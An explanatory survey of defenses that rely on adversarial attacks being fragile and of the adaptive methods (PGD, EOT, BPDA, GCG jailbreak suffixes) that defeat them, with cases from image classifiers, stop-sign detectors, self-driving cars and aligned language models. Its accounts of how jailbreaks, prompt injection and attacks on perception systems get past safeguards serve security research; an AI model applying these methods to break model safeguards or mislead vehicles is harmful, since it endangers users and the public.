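# Defenses that rely on attacks being fragile, and how adaptive attackers overcome them

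## The argument from fragility

An image classifier that recognizes a photograph of a car may misclassify it after an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small to see. A chatbot trained to refuse a dangerous request may comply after the user appends a particular string of characters. Attackers often find such inputs by automated search, and inputs found this way tend to be fragile, meaning that they stop working after a further small change, even a random one, that would barely affect how the system handles an ordinary input.

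Researchers have built defenses on the fragility of attacks since about 2017, first for images and later for text. The defender adds noise to an image, resizes it, or scrambles a few characters of a prompt, hoping to disrupt the attack while the model still handles ordinary inputs correctly. These defenses take little compute and often don't require retraining the model. Whether they work depends on what an attacker who knows about them can do.

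### Attacks and how researchers measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network assign it a chosen wrong label, and called the altered images adversarial examples. One small network correctly classified all its training images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, but misclassified every one after changes averaging 0.058, on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. Random noise almost twice as large caused no errors in the same network.

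A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a language model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. A related attack, prompt injection, uses instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim of a prompt injection, which may leak private data or delete files.

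For images, the standard method of attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the field's yardstick. The attacker first fixes a set of allowed images, for instance all those in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε. A loss function L(x, y) measures how wrong the classifier is on image x with true label y. Starting from a random allowed image, the attacker repeats one update:

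xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

The gradient ∇L gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, α is the step size, and Π pulls the result back to the nearest allowed image. The procedure is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is some reason to trust the procedure, since it suggests that other gradient-based searches probably wouldn't find much higher losses.

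Text is harder to search because it consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't be changed by small amounts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known automated method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG searches for a suffix to a harmful request that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply by agreeing. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist token replacements, then tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The original attack used a 20-token suffix and 500 steps of 512 candidates each, or about 256,000 trials. Zou and colleagues also optimized one suffix over 25 harmful requests for each of two small open models from 2023, and tested it on 100 new requests to the same model. The suffix for Vicuna-7B worked on 98% of them and the suffix for Llama-2-7B-Chat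 on 84%.

Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempted goals that the attack achieves. They mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what they may change and what resources they may use. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which includes the model's weights and the details of the defense, to black-box access, which includes only the model's outputs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that a threat model is part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, warns against comparing success rates across threat models.

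*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defense should not count as secure in the way a cipher does if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. The cost of an attack does deter real attackers, but a defender who relies on it has to say so and state how high that cost is.

A static attack is made without regard to the defense being tested and is often reused from earlier work. An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that adaptive testing of image defenses went from almost nonexistent in 2017 to nearly universal by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they examined, usually because the designers had tested their defense with an attack adapted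 to an earlier one. Nasr and colleagues found that language-model work was further behind, with most evaluations relying on fixed lists of old prompts or generic searches with small budgets. They broke twelve defenses, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

### Three premises

The case for defending by disturbance has three parts.

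1. Attacks found by optimization work only in a small neighborhood of the exact input that the search returned.
2. The defender can move inputs out of that neighborhood without harming ordinary inputs.
3. The attacker cannot find attacks that work in a larger neighborhood, or cannot afford to.

If all three hold, the defense works. An early design illustrates the kind of evidence used for each premise. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) took a handwritten zero and made nine adversarial versions of it, one for each wrong digit. They sampled 10,000 points from a small cube around each version, and the classifier labeled most of the points as zero. They therefore proposed classifying any input by majority vote over such a cube, a procedure that relies on premise 1. For premise 2, they chose the largest cube that did not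 reduce accuracy on a set of ordinary images. They tested premise 3 with an attacker who takes a finished adversarial image and amplifies the change to push it further past the boundary. Doubling the change gave this attacker a 64% success rate on MNIST.

Cao and Gong interpret that result as evidence that the defense holds up, which is generous. Nearly two thirds of the attacks succeeded, and amplifying an existing attack is a crude way to search for a robust one.

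Other designs rely on premise 3 more openly. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing and padding each image at random, because the attacker does not know the specific transformation in advance. But an attacker who knows the range of transformations can optimize for average success over all of them, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). For text, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) formalized premise 1 in *SmoothLLM* by calling a suffix k-unstable if it fails exactly when someone changes k or more of its characters. They found that changing a small percentage of the characters in GCG suffixes often cut the success rate by more than a factor of ten. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) still starts from a version of the same definition.

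### From the attacks on hand to every attack

One can compare such findings using an attack input's survival rate, which is the probability that the input still works after a random change drawn from a given distribution. Any reported rate has to include the distribution, because an input may still work after noise is added to every pixel but fail after a small rotation.

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made a very similar measurement before the defenses existed. For each of three classifiers, they made 125 adversarial images, added noise to each 100 times, and counted how often the label stayed the same. They were motivated by a dispute about the geometry of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues had described them as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014),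 in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead attributed them to the largely linear behavior of neural networks, which would make the misclassified regions broad. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) describes another early measurement, which had found the pockets fairly large and locally continuous.

Tabacof and Valle's results supported the view that adversarial images lie in broad regions. They needed noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial distortion to move every image out of its adversarial region. The original images were even more stable under noise, and defenders hope to exploit that difference. In almost every experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, either all the noisy copies kept their label or all of them switched. A moderate average survival rate can therefore come from a mixture of very fragile and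 very sturdy attacks, and an attacker can keep only the sturdy ones.

The experiments show that the attacks tested have low survival rates, but the defense needs every attack allowed by the threat model to have a low survival rate. The tested attacks were not chosen for their ability to survive. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that crosses a boundary. Such a search ends just past the boundary, so a nudge can send its result back. The fragility may therefore come from the search's objective and not from a shortage of sturdier attacks. GCG likewise scores only the exact string it is building, regardless of whether nearby strings would also work.

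*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) found that small changes to non-adaptive attacks often restored the correct label, but that an attacker could close this "recovery window" and make random noise ineffective as a defense. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their environments, cautions that evidence of robustness to random corruption is not evidence of robustness to an adaptive adversary.

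### Three things that look like fragility

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the inputs near it, and papers on defenses do not always distinguish between the reasons for failure.

Fragility is different from failure to transfer. An attack transfers if it also works on a model it wasn't optimized for, whereas it is fragile if small changes to the input stop it from working on the same model. GCG suffixes can transfer well and still be fragile. Zou and colleagues tried a handful of suffixes, optimized on open models, against GPT-3.5, and for 86.6% of the harmful requests at least one suffix worked. Robey and colleagues broke suffixes produced by the same method by altering a few characters. Zou and colleagues also found that as they ran the optimizer longer, success against other models rose and then fell, although the loss on the source models did not get worse. They suspected overfitting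 to the source models.

An attack can have low confidence, meaning that the classifier scores the wrong label only slightly above the others, without being fragile. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) built attacks that needed only a small lead in score, but needed it at twenty nearby points at once. These attacks withstood noise, and they needed less distortion than attacks built for a large lead at a single point. The distortion was 0.158 against 0.214 on MNIST, and 1.13 against 2.86 on the small color images of CIFAR-10, where pixels range from 0 to 255.

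An attack can also fail because the attacker's search is weak. Zou and colleagues tested four methods on making Vicuna-7B output an exact harmful string, giving each method 20 tokens and 500 steps. Two of the older methods never succeeded, a third succeeded 25% of the time, and GCG succeeded 88% of the time. Anyone who had tested the same model with only the two weakest methods could have reported perfect robustness. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) proposes a check for this problem. The tester first finds a working attack by brute force, then runs the optimizer over the same search space. Because at least one attack is known to exist there, a failure to find one is evidence of a weak optimizer rather than a robust model.

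### A toy example

The geometry is simple enough to work through for a linear classifier, which separates its two answers by a flat boundary. Suppose an attack input lies on the wrong side, at distance m past the boundary, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate. Noise parallel to the boundary changes nothing. The part perpendicular to it is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are. The attack survives unless that number carries it back by more than m, so

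survival rate = Φ(m/s),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An attack that has barely crossed, with m/s = 0.1, survives about 54% of the time. One with m/s = 2 survives about 98% of the time.

At the first figure, the defender stops nearly half of the attempts, but loses this benefit by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies to make the answer more reliable. The attack that barely crosses the boundary wins the vote about 79% of the time with 101 copies and more than 99% of the time with 1,001. The sturdier attack almost always wins. Noisy copies of a point on the wrong side of a flat boundary land on that side more than half the time, so as the number of copies grows, the vote converges to the undefended classifier's answer.

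For the vote to help, the survival rate has to be below one half, and that takes a different shape. Let the wrong answer occupy a thin slab of thickness w, with correctly handled inputs on both sides and the attack input in the middle. The survival rate becomes 2Φ(w/2s) − 1. At w = 0.2s the attack is again 0.1s from the nearest boundary, but it now survives only 8% of the time, and 101 copies will outvote it almost without fail. The balance tips at a thickness of about 1.35s. Noise and voting therefore help only where the attack sits in a thin pocket surrounded by correctly handled inputs. (Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer, can come with a proof, but the proof covers only changes up to a certain size.)

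The toy model also quantifies premise 3. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used the same geometry to infer the distance to the boundary from the error rate in noise: if a linear classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of a clean image, the boundary must lie 2.33s away. To cross it and reach 98% survival, an attacker has to move the image about 4.33s in total, not quite double that distance. A typical noise vector is far longer, with length 55s for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 coordinates. The attacker needs less than a tenth of that length because the entire change is perpendicular to the boundary.

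Real networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that several image classifiers came close to the linear prediction for how far away the nearest error lies. The linear picture is still incomplete, because a flat boundary never yields a survival rate under one half, yet Cao and Gong's votes recovered the right digit. When He and colleagues examined the boundaries directly, they found that a small step in nearly every direction from an ordinary minimal attack led back to the original class. The region of the wrong class probably bulges toward the clean image, so that a minimal attack stops at the tip of the bulge, where the original class surrounds it much as in the slab. The "small" cube was also large compared with the attacks it was correcting. On MNIST it allowed each pixel to move by up to 0.3, an average disturbance of about 0.17, which is more than twice the attacks' 0.073.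 This fits what Tabacof and Valle had seen.

Further from its edge, the misclassified region is wide enough to defeat the region vote. He et al. tested the vote with 100 copies per image. Against ordinary minimal attacks, it gave the right answer 95% of the time on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. Against attacks optimized to work at twenty nearby points, accuracy fell to 1% and 5%. These attacks increased the distortion by a factor of 2.2 on MNIST and 1.4 on CIFAR-10, close to the toy model's estimate, and the slowest runs took about eight minutes per image on a single consumer graphics card. The attack images were still less stable under noise than ordinary images, so a defender could in principle respond by sampling from a bigger cube, but Cao and Gong had already chosen the biggest one they could use without losing accuracy on ordinary images.

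## Viewpoint changes and expectation over transformation

As a car approaches a sign, the sign grows in the camera's frame, the angle shifts and the light changes. These changes alter how a printed attack appears to the camera, without any action by a defender. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that they would be enough to protect self-driving cars from altered stop signs. Their experiment was an early test on physical objects of the premise that attacks are fragile.

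### Stop signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues photographed stop signs from a car and altered 100 of the pictures so that YOLO, a popular object detector, would miss the sign. (A detector has to find the objects in a scene before it labels them, whereas a classifier labels a picture as a whole.) They printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed the printouts from 0.5 m and 1.5 m, roughly equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few meters away. They then computed the destruction rate, the share of working attacks that stop working after a transformation T, in this case printing and photographing:

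d = Σₖ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(X′ₖ)] · C(T(X′ₖ)) / Σₖ C(Xₖ) · [1 − C(X′ₖ)]

Here Xₖ is a clean image, X′ₖ is its altered version, and C is 1 when the network classifies an image correctly and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the attacks that work digitally, and the numerator counts how many of those stop working after T. The destruction rate is one minus the survival rate, averaged over a set of attacks.

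For an attack built by repeated gradient steps, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 m to 86% at 1.5 m. Both rates rest on few signs, because the detector found only 65% of the clean printouts at 0.5 m and 28% at 1.5 m. The published rates match counts of 21 in 65 and 24 in 28, which suggests that the denominator was the number of clean printouts the detector found. At 1.5 m it found 27% of the attacked signs, almost the same as for clean ones, so the attack did nothing there, but the detector was already missing most signs without it.

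An attack could also work better from farther away. When Lu and colleagues attacked a traffic-sign classifier with 30 other photographs, one attack's destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back. They attributed this to coarser patterns, which a camera can still resolve at a greater distance. Each pattern apparently worked best at a particular distance, and none of the three search methods was designed to cover more than one.

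Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove toward it. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a car could therefore protect itself by taking a running majority vote over frames. This is Cao and Gong's region vote with the car's motion in place of random sampling, and it has the same weakness. They left open whether anyone could construct an attack that works from most views. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact."

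### Optimizing for the average view

Athalye (2017) responded within a week in *Robust adversarial inputs*. The post confirmed that ordinary attacks are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by a factor of just 1.002 restored the correct label. But it also showed altered pictures that stayed misclassified at many scales and angles. Athalye and Sutskever (2017) described the method for making them, expectation over transformation (EOT), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*.

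An ordinary targeted attack looks for an altered image x′, close to the original x, that makes the classifier as confident as possible in a chosen wrong class y*:

maximize log P(y* | x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The constraint is the same per-pixel limit as in PGD. The objective depends only on x′, so there is no reason to expect a solution to remain adversarial when the image is zoomed.

EOT begins with a distribution T over the transformations the attacker expects, such as zooms, rotations and changes of light. The attacker maximizes the average over that distribution:

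maximize E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) ]

For a physical object, the constraint has to change too. The attacker controls the surface texture, but people and cameras only see views of the object, so the sensible thing to limit is the average visible difference,

E_{t∼T} [ d(t(x′), t(x)) ] ≤ ε

where d is a distance between two pictures. It is easier in practice to turn the constraint into a penalty with weight λ:

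maximize E_{t∼T} [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Write F(x′, t) for the expression inside the brackets. To climb this objective, the attacker needs its gradient with respect to x′. Because T does not depend on x′, the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E_{t∼T} [ F(x′, t) ] = E_{t∼T} [ ∇F(x′, t) ]

The attacker can't compute the right-hand side exactly for a continuous range of views, but the average over a few random samples is an unbiased estimate. So at each step the attacker draws new transformations t₁, …, tₙ, averages the n gradients and moves x′ in that direction. Each step takes about n times as much computation as in an ordinary attack. To compute each gradient, the attacker applies the chain rule through the transformation. This is easy for zooms and rotations, and also for a rendered 3D object, because with the camera and lighting fixed,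 each rendered pixel is roughly a weighted sum of texture pixels.

The quantity that EOT maximizes, the average of log P over transformations, gives a lower bound on the survival rate. Whenever the target class fails to win, its probability P is at most one half, so −log P is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. By Markov's inequality, the share of transformations under which the target class fails is at most the average of −log P divided by 0.69. Bringing that average down to 0.1 therefore guarantees the attacker a survival rate of at least 85% under T.

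Drawing new transformations at every step, as expectation over transformation (EOT) does, helps an attack work across a whole range of them. Athalye and Sutskever tried to make a classifier label a cat as an oil filter at every zoom from 1× to 5×. An ordinary attack worked only at 1×. An image optimized for five fixed zooms worked at those five but failed in between. EOT worked across the whole range.

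A later version of *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* reports larger tests, in which attacks on 1,000 images worked under an average of 96.4% of random combinations of zoom, rotation, shift, brightness change and noise. For 200 simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%. The researchers also 3D-printed a turtle with a texture optimized to make the classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, another wrong class 16 times and a turtle twice. It labeled a baseball meant to pass for an espresso as espresso in 59 photographs, as another wrong class in 31 and correctly in 10. The photographer simply walked around the objects and moved them about, so these percentages don't estimate a success rate for any defined distribution.

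Even so, the results are enough to reject the general claim that attackers cannot find inputs that work over a large neighborhood. They also threatened defenses that transform the input at random. But they do not show that such an attack would work on the stop signs. For the 3D objects, the simulated camera distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled theirs. The range for the cat was a factor of five, but the cat was a flat picture that filled most of the frame, and the target was a classifier.

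### The price of a wider range

An attack that has to work under more transformations has fewer inputs to choose from, because each input must work under all of them. Adding a transformation can therefore only move the nearest working input farther from the original image. With Athalye and Sutskever's method, for example, robustness to rotations of up to 30° took a smaller change to the image than robustness to rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and 3D objects generally took larger changes than flat images. At the extreme, if T replaces every pixel with a random value, no attack can work, but the defender gains nothing because the transformation also destroys clean images.

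The group that had doubted such attacks produced the best figures on what they require. In October 2017, its paper *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reported that altered signs by Evtimov and colleagues, which had fooled a classifier, did not fool two standard detectors, and that there was "currently no evidence" of patterns that could withstand the full range of scales, angles and lighting. By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had built such patterns, which they describe in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*.

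They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each film. Using 12 of the films, they searched for a single pattern that, when mapped onto the sign in every frame, minimized the average score of the most confident stop-sign box from the detector Faster R-CNN. This is essentially EOT with filmed views instead of simulated ones. They then tried two simple defenses: halving the image's resolution and then restoring it, and smoothing away fine detail. The table gives the number of frames in which the detector still found the sign.

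| Attack | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, then resampled | Attacked, then smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Many views, pattern 1 | 110/110 | 1/110 | 8/110 | 8/110 |
| Many views, pattern 2 | 110/110 | 10/110 | 18/110 | 9/110 |
| Many views, pattern 3 | 40/40 | 1/40 | 1/40 | 2/40 |
| Printed sign, pattern 1 | 109/187 | 121/185 | 118/185 | 116/185 |
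| Printed sign, pattern 2 | 77/159 | 86/201 | 84/201 | 88/201 |
| Printed sign, pattern 3 | 151/205 | 78/209 | 72/209 | 85/209 |

Both defenses undid the single-image attack in every frame but recovered almost nothing against patterns optimized over many views. The detector was the same throughout, and only the search's objective and the size of the change differed. This is good evidence that the single-image attack was fragile because of its objective.

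Tiny alterations were enough to fool the detector on one image, but the patterns that worked across views were large and obvious. The third pattern was extreme, and it was the only one that clearly worked in print, where it cut detection from 74% of frames to 37%. Its success depended on the scene. With a brightly printed copy in front of trees, the detector missed the sign in all seven close-up frames, but against the sky it found the sign in 22 of 24. The clean signs used for comparison were smaller than the altered ones, so the printed patterns may have done somewhat better than these counts suggest. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed.

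Other attacks also relied on visible changes to work across viewpoints. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes a physical attack on Faster R-CNN with changes that a person would probably notice, though they would not mistake the sign for anything else. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) found that the alterations used against classifiers were not enough to fool a detector, and reports posters and stickers that hid a stop sign from one at varying distances and angles. An attack can therefore work across a wide range of views if the threat model allows visible changes. There is little reason to rule them out for a stop sign on a public road, where graffiti and stickers are common.

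### From the detector to the car

The original claim, however, was about cars. A car captures many images of a sign before it has to brake, and a missed detection matters only if it changes what the car does.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested published stop-sign attacks on a simulated car with object tracking, planning and control. They filmed printed signs on a real road to measure how often each detector missed them at each distance, then made the simulated car miss signs at the same rates. At 25 to 35 mph, none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign, even though the best attack had a 71.2% average success rate against its detector.

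That 71.2% success rate overstates the attack's effect, because it averages over nine distance ranges out to 45 m, and beyond 20 m this detector missed the clean sign too. By the same measure, a sign with no attack on it would score about 66%. The attacks were weak close to the car, where detection mattered. One attack on another detector left 90.4% of detections intact between 15 and 20 m, just before a car going 30 mph has to brake.

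The evidence so far favors Lu and colleagues, but the attackers had used EOT with a poor choice of T. They had chosen a range of apparent sign sizes without justifying it and treated every size in it as equally likely. For a sign of width L at distance D, a camera with focal length f records a size s = fL/D. A car at constant speed spends the same time on every meter of road, so the number of frames at size s is proportional to |dD/ds| = fL/s², and most frames show a small sign. Wang and colleagues sampled sizes from this distribution, and only at distances where missing the sign could still prevent the car from stopping in time. Violations rose from zero to about 70% of runs on average, and from zero to all ten runs for one attack at 35 mph.

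Narrowing the range helped because covering a wider range makes the attack harder here too. The patch could not grow to compensate, so it succeeded less often. In a purely simulated comparison, a patch optimized for signs between 30 and 100 pixels in size worked 70.5% of the time on average, and one optimized for 30 to 416 pixels worked 51.9% of the time. At distances between 10 and 15 m, the success rates were 68.3% and zero, respectively.

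Production cars have been harder to attack. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sign-hiding attacks on four recent car models from best-selling US brands. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both hiding a stop sign from the same car model. The attackers had no access to the cars' software and built their patterns on public recognition models, so some attacks probably failed because the patterns did not transfer to the cars' software, and these failures have little to do with viewpoint.

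The researchers did find one cause that has everything to do with viewpoint. Three of the four models remembered a sign after seeing it for a single second, and kept it in memory until the car had driven past, even if the sign had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work in every stretch of the approach long enough for the car to memorize the sign. To conjure up a sign that isn't there, it has to work in only one. If an attack succeeds with probability fⱼ in stretch j, and the stretches are independent, then

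hiding rate = Π fⱼ and false-sign rate = 1 − Π (1 − fⱼ)

With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, hiding works 3% of the time and a false sign 97%. When Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to hiding attacks made with full knowledge of the detector, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for one attack, from 47.5% to 5.2% for another, and from 87.1% to 45.1% for a third.

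For hidden signs, the 2017 claim has held up fairly well, though acting on one clear view of a sign protects a car better than the majority vote Lu and colleagues had in mind. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adds a more basic reason not to worry: an attacker can knock a stop sign over or put a bag on it, and a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

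The claim fails for false signs, because the memory that defeats a hiding attack helps the attacker here, and recent attacks exploit long viewing distances. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes posters, designed with an image generator, that look like street art or logos to most people but register as traffic signs to a detector. The detector reported the false sign in 83.3% of video frames, averaged over distances up to 30 m, several angles and three light conditions, although the figure for stop signs dropped to 47.8% at night. Two production cars displayed the false sign in 97% of drives past the poster. In a driving simulator, the poster caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs, while earlier false-sign attacks caused none. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly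 to range, since the detector picked up their poster from about 30 m and the best-known earlier pattern only from about 15 m.

An attacker also doesn't need a single pattern that works under all conditions. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used a screen on the back of a vehicle ahead to attack driving models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. They optimized a set of patterns against the worst backgrounds and sensor errors within set limits, rather than averaging over them as EOT does, and switched between patterns according to how the victim responded. They aimed to divert the car to a different destination without breaking traffic rules, and succeeded on 34 of 39 routes in simulation. The moving viewpoint was supposed to disrupt the attack, but here it also gave the attacker repeated chances to correct it.

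Tests of defenses have been slower to change. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports an experiment much like the one from 2017. Stickers were placed on a real speed-limit sign, which was photographed from four distances between 76 and 458 cm. Four ordinary classifiers classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, compared with 12 of 16 for the same four with the proposed defense. The stickers were made for fixed target models rather than for the defended ones, and the paper leaves adaptive attackers to future work.

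## Obfuscated gradients: when the search fails but the attack exists

EOT works on zooms and rotations because the attacker can calculate how each pixel of the transformed image depends on the original. Around 2017, several research groups built image defenses that interfered with this calculation. The defenses rounded pixel values, rebuilt images from patches of other images, or switched off random parts of the network, and standard attacks such as PGD mostly failed against them. But as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns, a defense can make the search for adversarial images fail without making those images any rarer.

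Rounding the input can make the search fail even though an attack exists. Suppose a defender rounds every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to one of eight evenly spaced levels. A tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient of the loss is zero nearly everywhere and PGD has no direction to move in. But with a limit of 0.031 per pixel, the usual one for CIFAR-10, the attacker can still push about 43% of pixels across one of the seven thresholds between levels, assuming that pixel values are evenly spread. Each pixel that crosses a threshold jumps by 1/7, or 0.143, which is more than four times the limit.

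The general name for this effect is gradient masking. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several forms, in which the gradient may be too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. CLEVER is a score meant to give a lower bound on the change needed to fool a model. Gradient masking made it overestimate that change, just as it can make attacks fail.

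In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design rather than from training. They examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and his coauthors circumvented six of those completely and one partly, each under the threat model its designers had chosen.

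### Shattered gradients and the smooth stand-in

A gradient is shattered if it is missing or incorrect, either because a step of the defense has no usable derivative or because the calculation is numerically unstable. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) wanted this property, and wrote in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* that a defensive transformation should ideally be complex, non-differentiable and perhaps random, so that attackers would struggle even if they knew exactly how it worked.

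They tried five transformations on ImageNet photographs. Three were simple: averaging the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops, reducing pixel values to 3 bits (the eight levels above), and JPEG compression. The fourth, total variance minimization, drops a random half of the pixels and fills the gaps with the smoothest picture consistent with the rest. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from a library of a million small patches from clean photographs, so that no pixel the attacker touched remains.

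In their gray-box tests, the attacker had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the transformation. Averaging over crops correctly classified 40–60% of the attacked images, when the most one could expect was 76%. Total variance minimization and quilting correctly classified 30–40%. Guo and colleagues concluded from the crop results that adversarial images are sensitive to position and scale. This is the same fragility premise, and the evidence for it again came from static attacks.

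To see what an informed attacker can do, let g be the transformation and f the classifier, so that the defended system computes f(g(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker wants is

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = g(x)

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g. The second factor is just the ordinary gradient of the undefended classifier, which the attacker can compute. All the trouble is in J, which for rounding is zero.

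Athalye and colleagues proposed leaving the defense in place when running the system forward, but using a smooth stand-in for it when computing gradients. They called this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. It amounts to replacing J with the identity matrix:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), at z = g(x)

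At each step, the attacker transforms the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the transformed image, and applies that gradient to the untransformed one. In the rounding example, a pixel that should get brighter increases for several steps with no effect on the loss, until it crosses a threshold and its rounded value jumps.

The identity is a reasonable stand-in for g because g(x) has to be close to x. A defense that changed pictures beyond recognition would ruin accuracy on ordinary inputs. The second premise of the fragility argument, that the disturbance spares ordinary inputs, therefore helps the attacker here. When g does something more drastic, such as changing the format of the input, the attacker can use any differentiable function that roughly imitates it. The individual gradients are slightly wrong and the search may need more steps, but the errors tend to average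 out over many steps. The attacker still has to use the real defense in the forward direction. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in in both directions, they were in effect attacking a different system, and the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

They attacked the cropping defense with EOT alone, and 3-bit rounding and JPEG compression with BPDA, using the identity function. Total variance minimization and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so they attacked those with EOT and BPDA combined. Against the strongest of the five defenses, accuracy fell to 0% and the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label every time, at the smallest change size Guo and colleagues had considered. The defense might do better against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how the quilting works, but that is a weaker threat model.

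Thermometer encoding, a second defense, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. PGD can't take small steps through such codes, so the designers wrote their own attack, under which a CIFAR-10 model kept 50% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used a different stand-in for this defense. They replaced each jump from zero to one with a gradual ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0%.

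### Random gradients

If a defense makes a random choice each time it runs, the gradient is random too, and a step based on one draw may be useless for the next. The clearest example is the random resizing and padding from *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, which enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel picture to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then places it at a random position within a black 331 × 331 frame. Each picture has 12,528 possible results.

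The random layers lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points on ordinary images that four networks had all classified correctly. They also looked very effective against attacks built for the undefended network. DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, had cut Inception-v3's accuracy to 0%, and the random layers restored it to 98.3%. They helped much less against an attack that takes one fixed step of 10 (out of 255) along the gradient, raising accuracy only from 33.0% to 52.4%. The designers attributed the difference to iterative attacks overfitting the network. The difference also fits the toy model, since DeepFool stops just past the boundary and a large fixed step often goes further.

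The designers wrote that the strongest attack would consider all the random patterns, but that this was "computationally impossible" and "may not even converge." They instead tested attacks optimized against a small fixed set of patterns. According to Athalye and colleagues, the best such attack left Inception-v3 with 32.8% accuracy.

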